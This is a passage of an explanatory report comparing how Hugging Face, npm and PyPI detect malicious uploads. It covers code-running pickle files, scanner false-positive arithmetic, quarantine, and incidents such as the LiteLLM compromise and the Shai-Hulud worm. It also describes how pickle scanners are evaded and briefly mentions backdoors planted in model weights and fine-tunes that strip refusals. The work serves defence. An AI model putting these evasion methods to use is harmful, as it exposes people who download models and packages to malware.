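# Who checks openly published model weights: model hubs compared with npm and PyPI

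## Model hubs, package registries and what has to be checked

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training, and they determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has posted its weights online, so that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it, alter it and pass it on. Most people find such models on a model hub, a website where users upload and download them. The largest is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and later turned to hosting. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of five years of download records, dates Hugging Face's position as the main platform for open weights to 2019. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, place the site in a line of software-sharing sites that includes SourceForge, which opened in 1999, and GitHub, which opened in 2008.

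Package registries are similar to model hubs. A registry is a public store of reusable software that developers install by name, with one short command that also installs any other packages the software needs. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs npm, which serves JavaScript. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI, which serves Python. People who build AI applications often use a registry and a hub together, installing the software that runs a model from PyPI and downloading the weights from Hugging Face.

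Anyone can open an account and publish on all these sites, and npm charges nothing for public packages. *Categorizing package registries* (2025), a survey of the main software stores, contrasts npm and PyPI with stores where maintainers look at a package before it appears, such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R. Stores with this kind of review grow more slowly and catch problems earlier, although very few have maintainers who read source code systematically. npm has since moved some way towards prior review. Under the rules in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), a program scans each new package before anyone can install it, typically in about five minutes, and may block the package or hold it for a person to examine. PyPI and Hugging Face still publish uploads first and do any checking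 afterwards.

### Forks and file formats

Much of what people upload to a model hub is a reworking of somebody else's model. A fork is any model made from another one and uploaded separately, and there are five common kinds. A plain copy is the same set of files under a different account. A quantised copy stores the numbers less precisely, for instance in four bits each instead of sixteen, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and lets it run on a laptop, with some loss of quality. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that a program combines with the original weights when it loads them, and it does nothing without them. A developer makes a fine-tune by training the model further on new data and publishing the changed weights. This can do anything from changing the model's writing style to removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A merge combines the weights of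 two or more models, often by some form of averaging, with no further training. People also fork forks, so a file on the hub may be a quantised copy of a merge of two fine-tunes, each made by a different person.

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, counts 151,448 derivatives of models from Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba. Of these, 28,531 are conversions to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, and Qwen itself published 54 of those. These figures count uploads, not downloads, so Qwen's 54 may well account for a far larger share of downloads than of uploads. Even so, a person who searches the hub for a Qwen model that fits a laptop will mostly see files made by others.

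Whether opening a model file is dangerous in itself depends on the file's format. Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run code. The file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows one by one to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function already on the user's machine, and others call it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal attack in which the file imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, then calls it with text the attacker chose. The command runs before the model has finished loading.

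Safetensors, a format designed to remove this risk, holds only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, and opening it runs no code. GGUF packs the weights and the settings needed to use them into a single file, which programs also read without executing. A bug in the program reading either format could still let an attacker in, as with an image or a PDF, but that is a much smaller risk than using a format with built-in commands.

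Pickle is still used because it can rebuild complicated objects that a plain table of numbers cannot represent, and because PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has long used it to save them. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and users downloaded the most popular of these models 7.2 million times a month. The sample excludes older repositories, and the share is probably higher among those that predate the safer formats.

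### Four questions

"Checking a model" can mean asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one provides little information about the others. Each question has a counterpart for software packages, but models and packages differ in how much a checker can learn by reading them.

A package is unsafe if installing or running it does something hostile, such as stealing passwords. Reading the source code can reveal this most of the time, and a machine can do the reading. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds every place where a project's code touches something sensitive, such as the network or the file system, then traces backwards to collect the lines that lead there. The program passes only those lines to a language model, which judges their purpose. Run over 120,000 GitHub repositories, it found 564 malicious ones that nobody had identified before,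 at a cost of $338, or about a third of a cent per repository. The number it missed is unknown, but in tests across five programming languages it averaged 93.1% on F1, a score that penalises both missed malware and false alarms. The method needs source code, and PyPI also distributes compiled software, which is harder to read.

What has to be checked in a model depends on its file format. A pickle file has no source code in the usual sense, but a scanner can read its instructions without running them. There is little to check in a safetensors or GGUF file.

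**Does it come from the claimed publisher, unaltered?** This question also applies to packages, and reading the source cannot answer it, because code carries no reliable evidence of who uploaded it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) recounts that on 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for fetching data over the web, from the real account of its lead maintainer. According to *The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026), the attacker had tricked the maintainer into letting remote-control malware onto his computer, and the malicious versions stayed up for about three hours. A careful reader might have noticed that the new code was hostile, but nothing in it would have shown that the maintainer had not written it.

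Model hubs face the same account theft, and their forks can be hard to verify. An uploader who offers a four-bit version of a Qwen model is claiming that it was converted from the original. Anyone can verify a plain copy by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, with the original's. But quantising a model to four bits rewrites the contents, so the checksums of a faithful conversion and a doctored one will both differ from the original's. The downloader has to trust whoever did the conversion or repeat it with the same tool and settings.

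**Does the model behave as its publisher claims?** For a package, the question is whether the software does what its documentation promises and nothing more. A programmer can in principle settle that by reading the source, which spells out every step, but few people read that much code. The backdoor that an attacker slipped into XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux, in 2024 was partly hidden in binary test files, where someone reading the source would have little reason to look.

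Model weights have no source code to read. A safetensors file contains millions or billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will refuse to do or which phrase sets off a backdoor (planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). Researchers can tie some behaviours to particular patterns inside a network, but nobody can read a whole model as they would a program. The checker has to run the model and watch what it does, and may never type the trigger. Models and packages differ more on this question than on any of the others.

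**May a model be hosted at all?** In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, took an open language model, trained it on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. He had already let it post over 30,000 messages on the board. Gorwa and Veale report that three days after the upload the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and stopped visitors from trying it on the page. The staff, who had no content policy to apply at the time, then decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the objection has some force, since researchers who build detectors for toxic speech could use such a model too. The dispute was about whether to host a model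 that worked as advertised, and it did not involve malicious code or a false name.

Registries face the same problem with security tools, whose code can closely resemble malware. GitHub now requires npm publishers to declare such packages and include a text file describing their function and legitimate use, and GitHub staff may review them case by case. Reviewers can read the source to see what a tool can do, then use rules and judgement to decide whether the registry should carry it. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a store of content. This makes it harder to judge, because it can reproduce material from its training data, including copyrighted or illegal material, and nobody can list that material by looking at the weights.

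### Who could do the checking

The publisher knows the most about an upload, including which model a fork came from and what data went into it, but a wary downloader has no particular reason to take the publisher's word. The hub or registry receives every upload, controls the accounts and can remove files, so a check there protects all users. Security companies such as JFrog can scan public uploads without anyone's permission but cannot remove them.

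Intermediaries often repackage or select other people's work and release it under their own name. Unsloth, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantised builds and versions ready for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the company's report as quoted by Constellation Research. Debian does something similar for software. Users who trust an intermediary need to check only one name instead of possibly hundreds, but they inherit any mistakes it makes. Only the downloader knows what the model is for and which failures would matter, so a hospital and a hobbyist may need quite different assurances about the same file.

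### How much there is to check

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. JFrog (2026) counted 1.4 million new Hugging Face packages in 2025, more than from any other source except Docker Hub, which hosts ready-to-run software bundles. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

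npm is of a similar size. *The npm supply chain in 2026* found 4,334,379 entries in the registry's database on 27 August, a figure that includes placeholders and withdrawn packages and so sets an upper limit. The registry was growing by about 2,470 packages a day after deletions. PyPI is smaller, and in November 2026 PyPI's own counter stood at 940,478 projects and 1,141,869 users. That last number does not compare well with Hugging Face's 18 million or with the 17 million developers whom npm claimed in April 2025, because installing from PyPI requires no account and most people who do it never appear in the count.

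Traffic gives a better idea of how many people depend on PyPI, the smaller registry, which handles about 13 billion requests a day, including file downloads (PyPI, 2026). Its package archives total roughly 100 terabytes. The largest open model released in the first eight months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model. At two bytes per parameter, eighteen models of that size would take up about as much space as all of PyPI's archives.

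## How npm and PyPI find and remove malicious packages

PyPI publishes packages without reading them first, but it runs a few automatic checks. PyPI's (2025) review of that year lists one that flags typosquatting, in which a package's name is a likely typo of a popular package's name, and another that guards against malicious ZIP files. A package that steals passwords can pass both if its name is original and its archive is sound. People outside PyPI find most malicious packages. According to *Safety & Security Engineer*, PyPI's account of that job's first year, PyPI's own administrators filed six of the 907 malware reports counted from March 2024 onwards.

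PyPI receives so many uploads that reading them all is impractical. Users created more than 130,000 projects in 2025, or about 356 a day. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in early 2026 gives a rate of 700 to 800 a day. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) gives a range of 8,000 to 24,000 a month, taken from a talk by Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer. The higher daily figure may therefore describe the busier months. Including new versions of existing projects, PyPI received 3.9 million files in 2025.

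### From upload to removal on PyPI

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project. The attacker picks a name that resembles a popular package's, or invents a plausible one and persuades people to install it. Security companies and independent researchers scan new uploads for such projects, using their own scanners and computers, and report what they find to PyPI. Vu, Newman and Meyers describe this as a symbiosis in *Hunting malware on package repositories*, since PyPI gets reports with few false alarms and the researchers get publicity for their companies.

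For years researchers reported malware to PyPI by email. According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), each message went to all four administrators. Whichever of them picked it up read the package in a web viewer, checked the uploader's history, usually deleted the project, and replied. Sometimes two administrators answered the same message, and sometimes all of them missed one. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to every project's page in March 2024, visible only to logged-in users. It also gave selected researchers an interface through which their software can file reports directly. By that summer 76 reporters had used the new channels, and three of them had each sent more than 200 reports.

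An administrator then judges each report. When a newcomer offered to help sort reports in the Python forum thread *Malware Triage Volunteer Opportunities?*, an administrator replied that almost all of them were valid, so sorting them in advance would save little work. Between August 2023 and August 2024, administrators resolved over 90% of issues within a day, and more than 95% of those took less than a minute. Valid reports are quick to handle because the researcher has already done the slow work of finding the malicious code and showing where it is.

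If the administrator agrees with the report, PyPI deletes the project and often bans reuse of its name. Administrators can rebuild parts of a deleted project's records, but this is slow and they try it only in severe cases. Because deletion was hard to reverse, an administrator who was unsure about a report and wanted more time had to leave the package available to install.

In August 2024 PyPI introduced quarantine, which removes a project from the index that installers consult, so the usual commands can no longer fetch it. The owner cannot change a quarantined project, but an administrator can restore it intact. Fiedler designed the controls to work in a phone's browser because administrators often act at night, at weekends and on holidays. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and later restored one. Its owner had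 broken PyPI's rules by hiding what the code did, and fixed this when asked. PyPI deleted the others.

The quarantine Fiedler first built applies to a whole project. That suits a new project whose only release is malicious. But when an attacker slips one bad version into a package that thousands of people already use, quarantine makes the clean older versions unavailable too. Fiedler accepted this drawback, reasoning that such cases were rare and that quarantining single releases would have made the system more complicated.

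Quarantine also made it possible for PyPI to act without an administrator, because an administrator can reverse a mistaken quarantine the next morning, whereas a mistaken deletion would have been hard to undo. The administrator on the forum had already suggested that PyPI might take a project down automatically once several unconnected reporters had named it. Fiedler proposed quarantining a project after reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone would never be enough, so a rival or prankster could not take down a legitimate package with a handful of accounts. PyPI has since adopted a version of this in which a trusted reporter's report carries extra weight.

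### Who does the work and who pays for it

PyPI's administrators removed 38 projects in 2017, 137 in 2018 and 65 in 2019. The count rose to about 500 in 2020 and about 27,000 in 2021, then fell to about 12,000 in 2022. Most of the 2021 removals involved dependency confusion, in which someone publishes a package under the name of a company's private one, hoping that the company's computers will fetch the public version by mistake. The totals also include spam, and one person with a script can upload thousands of near-identical projects, so the administrators' work did not grow in proportion to the number of removals.

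PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. The security company ReversingLabs counted 891 malicious PyPI packages that year, down from 1,575 in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Reports can outnumber malicious packages because several researchers often report the same package. In 2024, for example, about 900 removed projects accounted for some 1,300 reports.

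PyPI's staff handled 66% of the 2025 reports within four hours and 92% within 24, and the slowest took four days. These times start when a report arrives, so they exclude the time before anyone notices. In July 2025, Hopper writes, attackers copied PyPI's login page at an address one letter different from the real one and captured the passwords and one-time codes of four maintainers who signed in. The attackers used these to publish two malicious versions of num2words, a package that spells numbers out as words. Those versions were available for hours before the first report, so a fast response could not protect people who had already installed them.

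Fiedler is the only person PyPI employs full time on safety, and the other administrators are mostly volunteers. If every report in 2025 had taken him a minute, the total would have been about 33 hours. That figure shows how much checking outside researchers do before PyPI sees a report. It understates Fiedler's workload, because difficult reports take far longer, someone has to be available even on a Sunday night, and he also builds the reporting tools and responds to attacks on accounts.

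Fiedler's post has always depended on donors. Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University paid for the first year and for the malware-reporting project. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, now supports his post and Seth Larson's, which covers security across the Python Software Foundation. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega helps to manage. GitHub, which runs npm, therefore also gives money to the fund that pays for PyPI's safety engineer.

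### Why PyPI stopped acting on its own scanner

PyPI once ran a scanner, an experimental system of "malware checks" deployed in 2020. The main check searched each package's setup file for suspicious patterns of text. Attackers favour that file because Python can run it during installation. An administrator was supposed to review the alerts and remove any malicious packages.

*Taming bad Python packages*, by researchers at the software security company Chainguard, measured how well the check worked on 168 known malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones that the researchers could safely assume were harmless, and 986 chosen at random, nearly all of which would also be harmless. The check flagged 58.9% of the malicious packages, 33.1% of the popular ones and 14.9% of the random ones. The researchers assumed 20,000 releases a week, 20 of them malicious, and concluded that an analyst would face more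 than 4,000 false alerts a week. Even at the lower rate for random packages, the check would raise about 3,000 alerts a week, roughly 12 of them for malicious packages.

Vu, Newman and Meyers then interviewed people for *Bad Snakes* who had dealt with PyPI's malware checks, including a PyPI administrator and one of the checks' developers. PyPI had stopped using the checks by then. The interviewees said they cared more about false alarms than missed malware, and that a registry would need a false-positive rate of "effectively zero" before it could run a scanner automatically. They also had better uses for scarce volunteer time, such as stronger logins, which protect every package on the site. Most malicious packages reach few or no real users, since many of their recorded downloads come from automated crawlers.

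The researchers tested two other scanners alongside PyPI's, and all three produced too many false alarms. When the scanners read every Python file in a package instead of only the setup file, they caught over 85% of the malware, but the false-positive rate also rose, in some cases above the rate at which they caught malware. False-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%, and a single harmless package set off as many as 145,799 alerts. Ignoring packages with only a few alerts didn't help, because a cutoff high enough to make the false alarms manageable missed nearly all the malware. Scanning a typical package took well under ten seconds on a laptop, and the main burden was the time people spent reading the results.

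### How many alerts are real

A scanner can be right about 99% of harmless files and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. To see why, suppose that a registry receives *N* files and that a share *p* of them, the prevalence, is malicious. The registry then has *pN* malicious files and (1 − *p*)*N* harmless ones. If the scanner catches a share *d* of the malicious files (its detection rate), it raises *dpN* correct alerts. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless files (its false-positive rate), it raises *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels *N* and leaves

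share of alerts that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When the prevalence of malware, *p*, is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the share of alerts that are real depends mainly on how the false-positive rate, *f*, compares with *p*. If *f* is a hundred times *p*, about one alert in a hundred is real, even if the scanner catches all malware.

Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 harmless files and 10 malicious ones. If it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files, it raises 1,010 alerts, of which 1,000 are false. At an assumed 15 minutes per alert, which will be too long for some files and far too short for others, one person would need about 252 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, to review them all. The table varies only the false-positive rate.

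| False-positive rate | Alerts | Share that are real | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (close to PyPI's old check on random packages) | 15,010 | 0.07% | 3,752 hours |
| 1% | 1,010 | 1% | 252 hours |
| 0.1% | 110 | 9% | 27 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 50% | 5 hours |

The detection rate has little effect on these numbers. If the scanner in the 1% row caught only five of the ten malicious files, the reviewers would save just over an hour. This explains why the administrators cared much more about false alarms than about misses, although a missed package can do more harm to the person who installs it than a false alarm does to a reviewer.

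Better scanners exist now. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that its developers ran on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144, and manual review confirmed that 113 of those were malicious, so the false-positive rate was about 0.05%. Of the 31 false positives, 25 were test demonstrations that used suspicious-looking commands for harmless ends, and six were pranks. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, one person could check all 144 in 36 hours, spread over more than five weeks.

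Part of that success came from the high rate of malicious uploads during those weeks, which was at least one in 570, or about 18 times the prevalence in the worked example. With ten malicious files in 100,000, the same false-positive rate would give about 48 false alarms, and only one alert in six would be real. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed, because the developers reviewed only the packages it flagged.

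### LiteLLM and Telnyx

PyPI's system of reports works well for obscure new projects. In early 2026 attackers put malware into two packages that people already relied on. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models in one format. Telnyx is a telecommunications company whose package lets programs use its services. The attackers obtained an upload token (a stored credential that works like a password) through a compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and published new versions of both packages. The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and keys from the machine, and sent them to a remote server.

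PyPI received the first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions 1 hour and 19 minutes after their upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours they were available. Many of those downloads probably came from automated build systems, which often hold the most valuable credentials.

PyPI used the download count to estimate how many installations fetch the newest version. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would be around 260,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are a little under half of that, and PyPI puts the share at 40 to 50%. The other installations were unaffected because they were pinned, meaning the developer had specified an exact older version.

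PyPI took longer to quarantine Telnyx. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later, for a total exposure of 3 hours and 42 minutes. Reports from trusted reporters triggered this quarantine automatically, without a decision by an administrator. The automatic route can be slower because the software acts only once it has received reports with enough combined weight, whereas an available administrator can act on one good report. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM, which brought it to PyPI's attention sooner. Two incidents are too few to show which route is generally faster.

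In both cases roughly half of the delay came before anyone had reported anything. Faster administrators could not have shortened that part.

### Waiting while others check

PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore any version published within the last few days. With a three-day cooldown, a developer who requested the newest LiteLLM during the attack would have received the previous version, and PyPI would have removed the malicious one before the cooldown ended. The installer uv already supports the setting, and PyPI expected pip, the standard installer, to add it in April 2026. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot, its tool for suggesting updates (GitHub, 2026).

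Cooldowns place no burden on the registry and very little on the user, but they depend on somebody else examining the package in the meantime. If every user waited three days and nobody scanned, the malware would just harm users three days later. Outside researchers make the delay worthwhile because their scanners can inspect a new version without anyone being harmed. The effect on reports like the 13 on LiteLLM is less clear. Those came from concerned users, some of whom had presumably installed it. If fewer people install new versions early, fewer can notice and report strange behaviour, and malware that hides well from scanners might last longer.

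Cooldowns also delay fixes. A new version may fix a security hole that attackers are already using, so Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. Cooldowns don't protect against malware that stays dormant until after the waiting period.

Pinning protects users in a similar way, particularly with a lock file, which records a checksum for every package so the installer can reject altered files. Pinning used to be less safe on PyPI because a release can consist of several files, such as builds for different operating systems, and an attacker with a stolen token could have added a poisoned file to an old, trusted version. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. As far as PyPI's staff know, no attacker had tried this before the change.

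### How npm does the same job

GitHub checks npm packages with its own scanner and staff. In an April 2026 post, it put the volume at over 30,000 packages a day. That figure must include new versions of existing packages, because the registry grows much more slowly. The scanner examined every version and found hundreds of malicious ones daily, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. GitHub gave the same reason for this review as PyPI's administrators had, that a false-positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

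By the formula, if 300 of 30,000 daily releases are malicious, a scanner that catches them all and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 600 alerts a day, half of them real. Sonatype, a software security company, logged a much lower rate earlier in 2026, around 46 malicious npm packages a day. At that rate, there would be about 345 alerts a day, 13% of them real. At 15 minutes per alert, review would take 11 to 19 eight-hour shifts every day. GitHub has not published the size of its review team or its false-positive rate, which may be far below 1%. Attackers also upload in bulk, so one decision can often cover thousands of packages. One campaign in 2025 put more than 150,000 malicious packages on npm in a couple of days.

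npm attracts most of the malware. OpenSourceMalware's *The software supply chain malware landscape* (2026), from a site that catalogues such attacks, counted 146,237 npm records in its database in May 2026 and 10,940 for PyPI. ReversingLabs found that npm accounted for 90% of the malicious open-source activity it detected in 2025.

### The worm of 2025 and its successors

In September 2025 a computer worm that security researchers called Shai-Hulud spread through npm without further effort from the attackers. The attackers had taken over some maintainers' accounts and added a script to their packages that ran automatically on installation. The script searched the victim's computer for credentials, including the tokens that npm uses to authorise uploads. If the victim also maintained packages, the malware used those tokens to publish infected versions, which spread the worm in the same way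 when other people installed them.

GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads containing known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, reports that the worm reached packages published by the security company CrowdStrike. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes a second wave that autumn, which stole a wider range of credentials and could also destroy data. ReversingLabs put the total for both waves at more than 1,000 packages. The worm did not infect PyPI, but PyPI staff found some PyPI tokens among the exposed credentials and cancelled them as a precaution.

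Similar attacks followed. In May 2026 attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of packages in the @antv family in a single hour. In August a campaign called ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. Muncaster (2026) reported more than 430 infected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a higher count in its title. The attackers released the infected versions through the project's own build system, so the packages carried valid proof of origin. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such attacks as routine.

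### What GitHub changed

GitHub has responded mainly by making it harder to publish with stolen credentials. Its September 2025 plan limited publishing to three routes: a login with a second factor such as a hardware key, tokens that expire after seven days, and trusted publishing, in which an identified build system uses short-lived credentials. Since June 2026, npm has made a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the maintainer time to notice a theft. Version 12 of the npm program also blocks installation scripts, which the worms had used to spread so quickly, unless the user approves them.

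GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes staged publishing, in which an uploaded version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A worm with a stolen token could add versions to the queue but could not release them. However, maintainers have to opt in, and those who do are probably not the ones most likely to lose a token. Several of the other measures apply by default, which InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) highlights.

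The publish-time scan of July 2026 is the most direct change, because it lets GitHub block a malicious package before anyone can install it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan for that reason but doubts the details. GitHub said in April that a person confirmed every detection, then in July promised a result in about five minutes. The article argues that nobody could staff a review queue that fast, so the decision to block must now be automatic. That is probably right for packages the scanner blocks outright. But GitHub's rules also allow it to hold doubtful packages for manual review, and the five minutes may apply only to the great majority that raise no alarm.

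The article also takes the new declaration for security tools as a sign that GitHub expects false positives. Only honest authors will make the declaration, and once a package includes it, every later version must too. Some of the burden of false alarms therefore falls on developers of legitimate security software.

OpenSourceMalware predicted that the scan would catch known malware, such as reused copies of the worm, but miss more patient attacks. Within weeks, the scan had missed known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that the security company Aikido had found four newly published packages carrying the same payload as the @antv attack in May, with an identical checksum. Comparing a file's checksum with a list of known ones is about the simplest check a scanner can make, and it produces practically no false alarms. Four packages are too few to show how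 often the scan fails, but the difficulty of detecting malware doesn't explain this failure.

### Two ways of staffing a registry

Outside researchers do most of PyPI's malware detection for free, and PyPI's own staff do little more than make the final decision. npm also takes outside reports, and says it confirms each one before removing a package. But GitHub also runs npm's malware scanner, so it has to sort through the alerts itself. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can presumably afford this. npm's system is harder to evaluate than PyPI's because PyPI publishes its response times and GitHub has published nothing comparable. OpenSourceMalware says that thousands of packages that credible researchers have reported as malicious remain on npm.

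PyPI may soon do more of the detection itself. Anthropic has given the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, and the planned projects include tools that would automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. PyPI received about 10,700 files a day in 2025. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of them and each alert took 15 minutes to review, the false alarms would take about 27 hours of work a day, and PyPI has one full-time safety engineer. At the false-alarm rate *MalGuard* achieved, they would take a little over an hour a day.

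## How a model hub scans uploaded files

Hugging Face scans a file only after publishing it and shows the result as a label on the file's page. It usually leaves flagged files up, and users decide how seriously to take the label. PyPI stopped acting on its own scanner's alerts because its administrators could not review all the false alarms. Hugging Face's pickle scanner has a comparable error rate, but Hugging Face shows the alerts directly to users, most of whom know less about malware than PyPI's administrators do.

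### From upload to label

Every upload to Hugging Face creates a commit, a saved change to a repository, which starts a malware scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the scan covers every file. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine that mainly compares files with a catalogue of known malware. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, supplies the scanning platform and a version of the engine adapted to the hub.

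The scan can take a few minutes, after which the file gets an "ok" or an "infected" badge. A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, and the page doesn't show which. Very large files may go unscanned. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German trade press article, cites Hugging Face documentation that limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter, so the limit would exclude many models that people run at home unless the publisher split the weights into smaller files.

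If the upload is a pickle file, the open-source program PickleScan also lists the functions that the file would import, without running it. The file's page shows this list with a label of safe, caution or unsafe. For example, a user apparently set up the Hugging Face repository *malicious-models-repo* to try out scanners, and a notice at the top of its page warns that six files "scanned as unsafe". Next to one of them is the name of the function it imports, which passes commands to the operating system. The files were all still there a month after the upload.

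Three security companies add their own results. Protect AI has scanned public repositories since October 2024 with Guardian, a program that covers pickle and several other formats that can carry code. JFrog joined in March 2025. Its scanner extracts any code it finds in a model and tries to work out what the code does, and it scans every few hours, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, followed in October 2025, when it and Hugging Face promised continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories (xcid and bquintero, 2025). A file's page now shows VirusTotal's verdict beside those of the other scanners, with a link to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025). JFrog warns its customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog finds nothing wrong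 with it, and the other way round.

None of these scanners stops a download. When one flags a file, a warning appears on the repository's page, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, which clears the warning. An attacker has little reason to do so, so somebody else may have to request the removal. *Malicious ML Model Report* (halaali198, May 2026) described a model whose malicious behaviour was detected by monitoring it while it ran, and recommended that Hugging Face's security team remove it. Hugging Face can disable a repository, and in two cases in November 2026 it did so within about a day of outside researchers finding the malware. A warning alone does not cause Hugging Face to disable a repository, and it does not help developers who never open the page because their code downloads the model by name.

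### Why lists of functions misjudge pickle files

A pickle file imports and calls functions, whether to rebuild a model or run an attacker's command. A scanner can usually list those functions by name, but must then decide which are dangerous. The open-source scanner ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, which flags known dangerous functions and lets everything else through. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, which accepts known harmless functions and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both, in effect treating functions on its allowlist as safe, functions on its denylist as unsafe, and functions on neither with caution.

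A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody has thought to add. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, who called such lists "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph". An allowlist can flag harmless files, because model files routinely import functions from machine-learning libraries, and there are too many of these for a short list to cover. Fickling's default allowlist contains little beyond a few of Python's built-in types, so it flags almost every real model.

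Better lists would not solve the whole problem, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, the standard Python function getattr looks up part of an object by name. Files for YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in pictures, use getattr to look up the step that processes an image. A malicious file could use it to look up the function that runs system commands. PickleScan checks only the function's name, so it gives both files the same label. JFrog (2025) found that the hub's scanners flagged a harmless test file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP for this reason ("FP" stands for false positive).

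Attackers and researchers have also got dangerous files past the scanners. ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had missed, and JFrog found one that was labelled safe but ran malicious code when opened. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven evasion examples from earlier research, and none could scan any of them. They then built two attacks of a new type. ModelScan read both and reported nothing, Fickling could not read them, and PickleScan flagged them only because they used a function it did not recognise.

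Users can also restrict what a pickle file may import instead of using a scanner. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, so most hostile pickle files now fail to load, but so do some harmless ones. PickleBall, a research tool that works on the same principle, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Users can turn off PyTorch's restriction to load a blocked model, but any malicious code in the file can then run.

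### How many warnings are real

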